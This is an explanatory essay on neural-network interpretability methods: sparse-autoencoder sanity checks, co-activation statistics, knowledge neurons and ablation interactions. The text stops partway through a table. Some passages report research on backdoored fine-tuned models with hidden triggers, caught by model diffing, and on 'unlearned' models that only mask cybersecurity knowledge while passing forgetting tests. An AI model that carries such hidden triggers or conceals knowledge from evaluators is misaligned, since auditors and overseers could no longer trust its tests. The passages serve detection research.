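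Single-token latents are easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores. In language, one word often expresses a whole concept. Heap and colleagues contrast this with chess, where Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. No single move in a game record represents a knight fork, so a network has to compute whether there is one.

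### Why random weights preserve co-activation

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The first is that the text already has sparse structure and random weights preserve it. Suppose that an input vector $x$ is a sum of feature directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of the features and most of them are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

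Multiplying by $W$ changes the feature directions but leaves $z$ the same. If the features for "Ireland" and "capital" occur together in the text 100 times more often than expected by chance, the lift measured with an autoencoder that recovers the features from the new vectors will still be 100, whatever $W$ is.

The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer network and trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs. Inputs built from sparse features were much easier to reconstruct with few active latents than unstructured noise was, but the difference was small once the data had passed through the network. They leave open which explanation matters more in a full transformer. This matters for co-activation because a surplus reflects the text under the first explanation, while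 under the second some of the latents may reflect only an arbitrary set of weights.

Individual neurons need a separate argument, since a random neuron doesn't recover any feature. It reads the stream along a random direction, and two such readings are correlated whenever the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the typical size of the correlation is

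$$|\rho| \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

When inputs vary equally in 4,096 directions, the correlation between two neurons with random weights is typically about 0.016 in size, and it can be positive or negative. When inputs vary equally in only 25 directions and hardly at all in the rest, the typical size is 0.2. If the readings follow a bell curve and a neuron counts as firing on its top 1 percent of tokens, a correlation of 0.016 gives a lift of about 1.1, meaning that the two neurons fire together about 1.1 times as often as they would if they were independent. A correlation of 0.2 gives a lift of about 3.4, and one of −0.2 gives about 0.18. Random weights therefore produce both surpluses and deficits of co-activation.

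Very common tokens have a similar effect. Two random neurons might both happen to fire on "the", which makes up 5 percent of a text, and each on a separate 1 percent of other tokens. They would then fire together on 5 percent of tokens. Independence predicts 0.36 percent, so their lift is about 14.

Heap and colleagues scored latents one at a time, but their result also affects how to interpret co-activation maps of trained models. A latent for curly brackets and a latent for semicolons would fire in the same blocks of code in a random network too. The division between code and English that Li and colleagues found may therefore appear with little or no training. Repeating Li and colleagues' analysis on a re-randomized copy of Gemma 2 would test this.

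The cluster that Clarke and colleagues found for amounts would be harder to get from random weights. All its latents fire on the word "of", and which of them fire depends on the surrounding words. Random attention layers would still pass some information about the preceding words to "of", so even this cluster needs to be compared with an untrained network. Stratifying by token would sharpen the comparison, because it removes any surplus co-activation between units that respond only to the current token and leaves only the surplus that involves context.

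### Randomizing the autoencoder

A high score can also arise because the autoencoder is free to fit whatever it receives. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore left the language model unchanged and made parts of the autoencoder random. One baseline had a fixed random decoder. Another let training move each decoder direction but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust each latent's threshold but not the direction that made it fire.

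On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with some learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Gemma was also fully trained, so its activations may have enough structure for a random direction to pick up something readable. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found readable random directions in BERT. The result therefore undermines the usual scores as evidence for particular latents, but it doesn't show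 that Gemma's activations lack learned structure.

An experiment on artificial data is more worrying for anyone who studies rare combinations. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder as many latents as there were features. When all features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another design recovered only three. In a more realistic case, where the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 percent, the top-k autoencoder recovered 43 percent. Three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common features.

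The loss is greater for pairs of features, because a pair can be counted only if both features have a latent. An autoencoder with latents for 8 percent of the features covers about 0.6 percent of the pairs, and even one with latents for 43 percent covers only about 18 percent. Most pairs of rare features would be missing from the counts, whatever the network had learned about them.

### Before and after fine-tuning

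Comparing a trained network with a random one can't show which part of the training produced a pattern, because the two differ in everything that training does. A narrower comparison is between a model before and after fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples. Anthropic likens this approach, called model diffing, to tools that show programmers only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Researchers have used it to study how chat models change and to reveal backdoors, behaviors that appear only in response to some trigger.

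Neurons are the easiest units to compare between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so each of its neurons has a counterpart in the same position. Autoencoders trained separately on the two models would introduce additional differences, as Paulo and Belrose found even for two runs on the same data. Neurons can't be matched by position between networks that started from different random weights.

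Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model. Some of the models had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behavior in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They mainly found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, with the neurons behind a new behavior largely having had their roles before fine-tuning.

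If that holds widely, fine-tuning may teach a model something new while changing little about what each neuron does. The change would be in when existing neurons fire, and therefore in which of them fire together. In Tulu, for example, neurons for hope might begin to fire near the end of a mathematical answer. Researchers should test this by running the base model and the fine-tuned model on identical text. If each model were run on its own answers, only Tulu's text would contain the word "hope", and the lift could rise just because of that difference. The comparison should focus on the token before "I hope", where a model that has learned the habit can already represent the coming sentence.

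Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the changes in neurons reveal what a model has learned. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a blind audit of 68 adapters (small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behavior), of which 58 had a hidden behavior and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. It identified the behavior in 40 percent of audits when it could see only the outputs, and in 61 percent when it could also push the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding neuron readings raised this to 75 percent.

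One of the adapters made a model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs, but the comparison still let the auditor with neuron readings identify it all three times. Narrow fine-tuning is a fairly easy case, though, because it leaves unusually strong traces in a model's activations. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of these traces.

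### When a model seems to forget

Unlearning offers the reverse comparison, which would be very useful for testing co-activation statistics if the unlearned copy of a model had really lost the knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that Shone and Dunlap used 1,987 multiple-choice questions to test 23 public models that developers had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks. On the standard test, in which the model picks a letter, accuracy fell towards chance while general ability held up.

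Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. The models had lost much of their ability to choose the right letter, but 14 of the 23 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

In the models that scored as most successful at forgetting, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but stayed weak on other text. These neurons seemed to disrupt the calculation of the answer without removing the knowledge. Other unlearning methods let the model work out the answer in its middle layers, then suppressed it near the end. In some models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state restored lost answers, while resetting random neurons had almost no effect.

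Changes like these would greatly affect co-activation. Suppose that cybersecurity text makes up 1 percent of all tokens, and that two neurons each fire independently on 1 percent of tokens before unlearning. Their lift is 1. If unlearning makes both fire on every cybersecurity token and nowhere else, their lift rises to 100. Someone who assumed that the unlearned model no longer had the cybersecurity knowledge would misread this co-activation as a sign of the loss, when it actually comes from the mechanism that hides the knowledge.

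Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model, so a correct answer need not come from what was there before. Resetting neurons is open to a similar objection, because it restores part of the original model. But a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold the answers to many questions, given how many neurons it usually takes to make a model get a single fact wrong. Comparing answer probabilities adds nothing to the weights, but it can still overstate what a model knows if the wording makes some answers more plausible.

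凤凰网 recounts that in 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its original level. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts produced different results.

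Unlearning methods differ in how much they disrupt the knowledge inside a model. Guo et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edited the components that look up facts. These edits held up better when the questions changed format and resisted attempts to relearn the facts, and some disrupted the model's internal knowledge more than any competing method did.

### One difference in the training data

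A model that never saw the material is a safer comparison than one trained to forget it. In the cleanest design, researchers train two networks with the same architecture, starting weights and training procedure on data that differ in one respect, then run both on the same text. Both networks should share any structure that random weights preserve or that comes from the text itself, along with the effects of learning language in general.

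Training a large model twice is expensive, so Anthropic and collaborators at AE Studio are trying to get the benefits of many separately filtered models from a single training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a group of extra neurons to every layer for each category of knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Training material in a category updates only that category's group, which developers can later remove. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

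What the comparison can test depends on what is changed in the training data. Leaving out every document about Ireland would remove the fact about its capital, but also the subject of Ireland and much of the vocabulary. A narrower change is to replace "Dublin" with "Cork" in every statement about the capital, so that both networks are trained on equally many mentions of Ireland and of capitals. The units for those two subjects would probably have much the same lift in each network, even though one had learned the true capital and the other a false one. This lift would therefore not be evidence that a network had learned the fact. A better candidate would be a unit that promotes "Dublin" as the next word. On the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", it should fire with the Ireland unit only in the network trained on the original data.

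Researchers would need to train several networks on each version of the data, because small random differences in training can also change a lift. With five networks per version, the chance that all five in the true-capital group have higher lifts than all five in the other group is 1 in 252 if the change in the data has no effect. Networks with different starting weights don't have matching neurons, so researchers would have to find the Ireland and Dublin units in each network by a rule they chose before looking at any lifts. A consistent difference would show that the changed data caused it, but the answer "Dublin" might still depend on other units.

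## Why frequent firing is not knowledge

A unit that promotes "Dublin" would fire rarely, because few passages call for that word. It would rank near the bottom of a list of units ordered by firing rate, far below units that fire in almost every sentence, even if the network could not name Ireland's capital without it.

Four quantities are easy to confuse: a unit's firing rate, its typical strength when it fires, its contribution to later computation, and the whole network's ability to answer questions that need the information. A high value for one does not imply a high value for the others.

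### A busy unit and a rare one

Suppose unit X fires on 30 percent of tokens, and switching it off raises the loss on each of them by 0.0001. Unit Y fires on one token in 100,000, but switching it off raises the loss there by 5. The loss on a token is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a rise of 5 divides that probability by about 148.

| | X | Y |
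|---|---|---|
| Firings in a million tokens | 300,000 | 10 |
| Cost of ablation per firing | 0.0001 | 5 |
| Average cost over all tokens | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
| New probability of a correct token that had 90 percent | 89.99 percent | 0.6 percent |

Removing either unit raises the average loss by a similar amount, so a researcher who looked only at that average would rate the two about equally important. But removing X hardly changes any prediction, while removing Y ruins ten predictions in every million. Although X fires 30,000 times as often as Y, only Y is decisive where it fires.

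Small samples make this worse. In 10,000 tokens, Y has about a 90 percent chance of never firing, in which case it would look like a dead unit. Collecting 100 of its firings takes about 10 million tokens.

A unit's firing rate also limits how unusual its combinations can look. Two units cannot fire together more often than the rarer one fires, so their lift can be at most 1 divided by the higher of their two firing rates. No pair that includes X can have a lift above 3.3, while the lift between Y and an equally rare unit could reach 100,000. Rare units therefore tend to rank higher in a map based on lift, and busy units in one based on raw counts, regardless of what the units contribute.

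The increase in loss per firing is an average, so large effects in opposite directions can nearly cancel. X would have the same average increase of 0.0001 if ablation raised the loss by 0.1001 on half of its tokens and lowered it by 0.0999 on the other half, even though X would then matter on every token where it fires. A large average increase doesn't make Y a unit for a fact either, because its ten tokens might all come from copies of one software licence that the network memorised word for word. Researchers still have to ask the network new questions to find out whether it knows something in the sense used here.

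### What the busiest latents track

Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce latents that fire rarely, so some researchers have treated latents that fire often as a fault and tried to train them away. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents are a fault. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens.

They took an autoencoder for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, found the directions that its dense latents cover, erased those directions from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. If the training procedure were producing dense latents, it should have produced new ones, but hardly any appeared. Erasing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The constant activity therefore seems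 to come from the language model rather than the training procedure.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions, with one firing for positive values of a quantity and the other for negative values. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens have such a partner, so the two can hardly ever fire together. If one fires on 40 percent of tokens and the other on 30 percent, independence predicts 120,000 joint firings in a million tokens, and the real count will be close to zero. That would be one of the clearest deficits on any map, but it would only reflect how the pair splits a single quantity by sign.

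Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could interpret into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | Whatever the current topic is, which differs between texts |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of next token |
| Alphabet | The first letter of likely next tokens |
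| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| PCA | The direction in which the activations vary most |

Most of these are things a model could use on almost any token. The distance from the start of a sentence, for example, helps predict when a full stop is due. Some nullspace latents seem to contribute to predictions by regulating confidence, without promoting any particular word. Erasing the direction of one of them greatly changed how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze the step that rescales the residual stream, which suggests the model adjusts its confidence through that step.

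The context-binding latents don't seem to have a fixed meaning. In one text, a latent was active in passages with facts about a casino, and its opposite partner was active in passages about a search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. To test this, the researchers pushed the model towards one latent of a pair, let it continue the text, and asked a second language model which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, the second model rated 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

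Co-activation counts over a large body of text would give such a latent partners on unrelated topics, from casinos to hospitals, and no description of what they share would fit. The latent might still have a consistent function within each text. Or it may track an abstract property that nobody has managed to name, a possibility Sun and colleagues could not rule out.

They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. So we can't tell from a high firing rate whether a latent is meaningful. The dense latents that have a clear function mostly do general bookkeeping. The model may use a position latent on nearly every token, but that latent would behave the same way in a model that gave Cork as the capital of Ireland.

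### Strong firings

How strongly a unit fires is often a better guide than how often it fires. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

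The 7.8 percent figure comes from tests that left alone one further expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the same rule kept about 18 percent of active neurons. The model still does without most of its weak activations, but the contrast is smaller.

Tigges and colleagues also found that stronger firings are easier to describe. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that fired the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. A second test is more impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. The researchers removed a neuron and put back activations that a model had guessed from the description alone, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage at high activations. The agents could also write passages that fired neurons more strongly than anything in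 a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that predicts new activations is much harder to get by accident than one based only on a neuron's top examples. Descriptions of the second kind have a poor record, since readers in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions too.

A small average rise in loss can hide concentrated damage, as it did for Y. If the model's loss is 2 per token, a rise of 2.9 percent is 0.058. That could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or a rise of 5 on 1.2 percent of tokens and no change on the others. So we can't conclude from the average that weak activations never matter. Someone interested in rare facts would have to check the tokens that depend on those facts.

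The router also complicates firing rates and co-activation. A neuron in an expert can fire only on tokens the router sends to that expert. Suppose an expert receives one token in 32, and two of its neurons each fire on a tenth of those, independently of each other. Over all tokens, each fires on 1 in 320 and both fire on 1 in 3,200, which gives a lift of 32. Any two independent neurons in that expert would have the same lift. Researchers can avoid this by counting only the tokens that reached the expert, which brings the lift back to 1. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, though this may not be true of the model Tigges and colleagues studied.

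### What a firing adds

Even a strong firing shows only what set the neuron off, not what it adds to the output. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel is a clear example. Shone and Dunlap found it by reading neurons' output vectors instead of their inputs. They checked such readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

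The "John" neuron contributes the same thing in texts about computer security as in religious texts, but co-activation counts would give a confusing picture of it. It would fire with neurons for passwords and hacking in the security texts, and with neurons for apostles and scripture in the religious ones. A researcher who saw only these partners might conclude that the neuron mixes two unrelated subjects. The long dispute over the cat-and-car neuron was also mainly about what makes a neuron fire.

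Neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases, which makes their contributions look much less mixed than their firings. But this is a rate per case, and large models use many neurons on each token. If 100,000 neurons contributed to a prediction and 1 percent of them added two unrelated concepts, there would still be 1,000 mixed contributions.

A neuron's clear contribution to an answer is also not knowledge of a fact. The "John" neuron contributes the right answer to two questions, but it would contribute the same name if it fired on a question about who wrote the third Gospel, where the answer is Luke. Knowing who wrote the Gospels requires the neuron to fire for the fourth and not the third, which depends on earlier parts of the network. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to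 it, so the fact is spread across neurons but can still be read from them.

Some of a model's neurons can fire more strongly even when its answers get worse. Shone and Dunlap found this in "unlearned" models, where some neurons fired far more strongly on cybersecurity text than they had before unlearning.

### Features learned equally well

It is hard to tell whether a language model has learned two features equally well, so a difference in their activity might reflect a difference in knowledge. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by training small networks on tasks with known answers.

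In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and a network with four layers had to report two things about it. The easy feature was the value of one particular input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The second feature is hard because changing any one of the four inputs reverses the answer, so no single input gives any clue to it. After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new examples. The layer just before the output therefore has the same role for each feature, which is to let the last step read it off.

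The researchers measured how much of that layer's activity each feature accounts for. If $\phi$ is the list of activations with their averages subtracted, and $\hat\phi_f$ is the best linear prediction of it from the feature $f$ alone, the share of variance explained is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi - \hat\phi_f \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2}$$

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5 percent. Most individual units responded to the easy feature. Even in units that carried information about the hard feature, the easy one usually explained more of the activity.

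A small example shows what this can do to co-activation counts. Let $e$ and $h$ be +1 when the easy and hard features are present and −1 when they are absent. Suppose that one unit's activation is $3e + h$, that another's is $3e - h$, and that a unit counts as firing when its activation is above zero:

| Easy feature | Hard feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 4 | 2 | 2 |
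| Present | Absent | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Absent | Present | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Absent | Absent | −4 | −2 | −2 |

Both units fire exactly when the easy feature is present. If that is half the time, their lift is 2, the highest possible for units that fire that often, and their phi is 1. By every measure based on firing, they are duplicate detectors of the easy feature. But a later layer can recover the hard feature without error by subtracting one unit's activation from the other's. A record of when the units fire does not contain this information, however much text it covers.

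Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and when Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and each version produces different activations. The researchers therefore tried crediting the hard feature with any activity that depended on its four inputs. This alone left a large gap, but when they also trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished and in some cases slightly reversed.

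Two other observations are hard to reconcile with the idea that activity measures learning. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard one. A simple classifier could also read the easy feature from the same layer of an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy, so training may contribute little to a strong signal for an easy feature.

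A feature's frequency in the training data had a similar effect. A network can learn a rare feature as reliably as a common one but represent it more weakly, so ranking features by activity underrates rare ones even on the tokens where they are present. In transformers, features that the network had to output earlier also tended to be represented more strongly. The pattern appeared across several network types and training methods, although some combinations weakened or reversed it. Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, but Lampinen and colleagues point to similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

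The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks that used the same inputs. Two networks with similar activity may therefore have learned different things, which makes it harder to infer shared knowledge from shared co-activation patterns.

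Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to see. Switching units off does not fully solve this, because researchers usually choose those units from the features they have already found.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an example of how a system could use a feature without any visible trace of it. Homomorphic encryption is a family of methods for computing on data while it stays encrypted. Anyone can carry out the computation, but only someone with the key can read the inputs or the result.

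A toy version needs only ordinary arithmetic. The key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, take the bit, add a small random even number and add a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, divide by 101 and look at the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0. The four inputs of the hard feature might look like this:

| Input | Bit | Encrypted as | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
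| W | 1 | 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 | 714 |
| X | 0 | 0 + 8 + 9 × 101 | 917 |
| Y | 1 | 1 + 4 + 12 × 101 | 1,217 |
| Z | 1 | 1 + 2 + 5 × 101 | 508 |

A computer without the key can add the four numbers to get 3,356. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 23, which is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1. That is the correct value of the hard feature, because W, X, Y and Z add up to 3. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encrypted bit that is 1 only if both original bits are 1. For example, 714 × 917 is 654,738, which leaves a remainder of 56 and decrypts to 0. Addition and multiplication are enough to build any logical computation, but the remainders grow with each step. This toy version fails once they reach 101, while full schemes have ways to keep them small.

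The encrypted numbers reveal almost nothing about the original values. Two of the three 1s in the table became even numbers and the third became odd, and encrypting W again would give a different number. Suppose that each unit in a system fired when some digit of these numbers was high. With a realistic key, each unit's co-activation with one that tracked the unencrypted W would be close to chance, even though every step of the computation used W correctly.

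Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for most practical purposes, and nobody has found a trained network that works this way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these practical pressures push both brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats. The case is useful mainly as a counterexample to the general claim that a feature must be absent from a system's computation if the system's activity shows no sign of it. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks come close to this extreme.

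### The "knowledge neuron"

Some researchers have looked for facts in single neurons by measuring contributions directly. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave language models sentences with a blank to fill and scored each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer. Let $P(w)$ be that probability when a neuron's activation is fixed at $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its actual activation. The score adds up the effect of raising the activation gradually from zero:

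$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\gamma = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

By this definition, the score equals the drop in probability when that neuron alone is switched off. Dai and colleagues called the neurons that scored high on many phrasings of a fact its "knowledge neurons". In two preliminary studies, they changed the weights connected to such neurons to update facts and erase relations.

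This is better evidence than a firing count, but Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that it still falls far short of showing knowledge. They ran the same search on grammar, using sentences in which a noun must agree with "this", "that", "these" or "those". In BERT, the search found two neurons. One appeared in every noun pairing with "these" or "those", and the other appeared in 93 percent of pairings with "this" and 75 percent of pairings with "that". The search adjusts its threshold until between two and five neurons remain, so the small number is partly a result of the method.

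Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that fits singular nouns but occurs more often with plural ones, which suggests that the neuron reflects which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off the neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between the right and wrong form. For facts, earlier tests of the same kind of editing had succeeded in between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and data.

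Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that changes a layer's weights to replace one fact with another. It did much better on the edited sentence, with success rates above 96 percent, but the change did not spread to related sentences the way a change in knowledge should. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". A model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

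They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. The grammar result alone doesn't establish that, since a network could store facts and grammar in the same way. The failed edits are stronger evidence, but the network might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. An edit to one would then leave the other intact, and both might still count as stored knowledge. In either case, changing those neurons or weights does not change the network's knowledge about Canada.

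*Darkness Visible* (2026) raises doubts about the attribution scores too. It repeats the search on 20 prompts in one layer with 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whose answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". A neuron that matters for nearly every answer can't be what distinguishes one answer from another. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, apparently because these neurons had been promoting common function words.

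The paper compares such neurons to a highway sign, which has a large effect on where drivers go but doesn't contain the destinations. The rise in probability when the 20 neurons are removed is odd, because by the definition above, removing any one neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. Either the effect of removing the neurons together isn't the sum of their individual effects, or the calculation departed from the definition. The result covers only one layer and few prompts, so it doesn't rule out neurons that are specific to a fact.

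### A neuron for Obama

Some neurons do come close to being a real-life Y. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to a single person or place, which they call entity cells. They gave models many different prompts about each of 200 well-known entities and compared every neuron's activation at the name with its usual level. If $z$ is the activation measured in standard deviations from that level, their score is

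$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron whose activity averages 10 and varies by 1 across prompts scores 100, while one with the same average that varies by 5 scores 20. The score is higher when a neuron's activity is strong and consistent for one entity, and it doesn't directly depend on how often the neuron fires in ordinary text.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of the top neurons were in the first six layers. The top neuron for Barack Obama was also the top neuron for most misspellings and variants of his name. Multiplying its activation by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In the same kind of test, 131 of the 200 neurons selectively affected recall of facts about their own entity.

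In the reverse experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the activations at that position to an average over many entities, and switched on a single neuron. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name. The correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3 percent of questions when they switched on the missing entity's neuron, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on another entity's neuron or none.

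The effects are large and specific, but the neuron probably does not contain the facts. It seems to identify Obama, and other parts of the network then find a spouse or a birthplace. Multiplying by −3 also makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual output, so the experiment shows that the neuron can block recall, but not that recall fails when the neuron is merely silent. The researchers also chose the strength of each activation separately, which they acknowledge may make the result look stronger than it is. Effects were weaker in the six other models they tested, and all 200 entities are famous.

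Evidence suggests that models find facts through several layers working in turn. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Only chosen layers processed Merkel's name, while the skipped layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers for that answer.

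In one illustration, the fourth and eighth layers are enough to produce the answer. Most facts needed more than one layer, often not adjacent, and no layer in the set could be left out. But for most facts, at least one other set of layers also produced the answer, usually one with more layers and deeper in the network.

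## Whether a combination does anything when units are switched off

If either of two sets of layers can supply the answer "German", switching off only one doesn't change the answer. A researcher who switched off one set at a time might conclude that neither matters. Two neurons can mask each other's importance in the same way, so finding out what a pair does takes at least three experiments: ablating the first neuron, the second, and both together.

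### The interaction effect

Let $d_A$ be the cost of ablating unit A, for example the drop in the probability of the right answer. Let $d_B$ and $d_{AB}$ be the costs of ablating B and of ablating both. The interaction effect is

$$I_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B$$

Suppose that ablating both units lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 0.1. At least three arrangements could produce that result:

| How the units work | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction |
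|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Each backs up the other | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| They act separately | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |

A and B could fire on exactly the same tokens, with the same lift, in all three cases. The cases differ in how later layers respond to the units' outputs. Suppose each unit adds 1 to the input of a later neuron. If that neuron activates only when its input passes 1.5, both units must fire to activate it. If an input of 1 already produces the full effect, either unit is enough. If the effect grows in proportion to the input, the two contributions add up.

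The sign of an interaction narrows down the possible mechanisms, but more than one can remain. A negative interaction can mean that the units form a chain, in which A is in an earlier layer and its only role is to make B fire. The damage is then 0.1 whether we ablate A, B or both, just as it would be if a later neuron needed both. Two neurons in the same MLP layer can't form a chain within one prediction, so this ambiguity arises only between neurons in different layers.

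A positive interaction can come from a third component. Suppose A and B each independently add 0.1 to the probability, and a later layer makes up the first 0.1 of any drop. Ablating either unit alone then leaves the probability unchanged, while ablating both lowers it by 0.1. The interaction is +0.1, although neither unit backs up the other. Researchers can test for such compensation, sometimes called the Hydra effect, by holding the later layer at its original activations during the ablations. Ablating either unit then lowers the probability by 0.1 and ablating both lowers it by 0.2, so the interaction disappears. They should freeze only the component they suspect, because freezing every later layer would also remove any real interaction that arises there.

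The scale of measurement matters too. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the log-odds of "Dublin", which are 3 in the intact network:

| Measure | Intact | One ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
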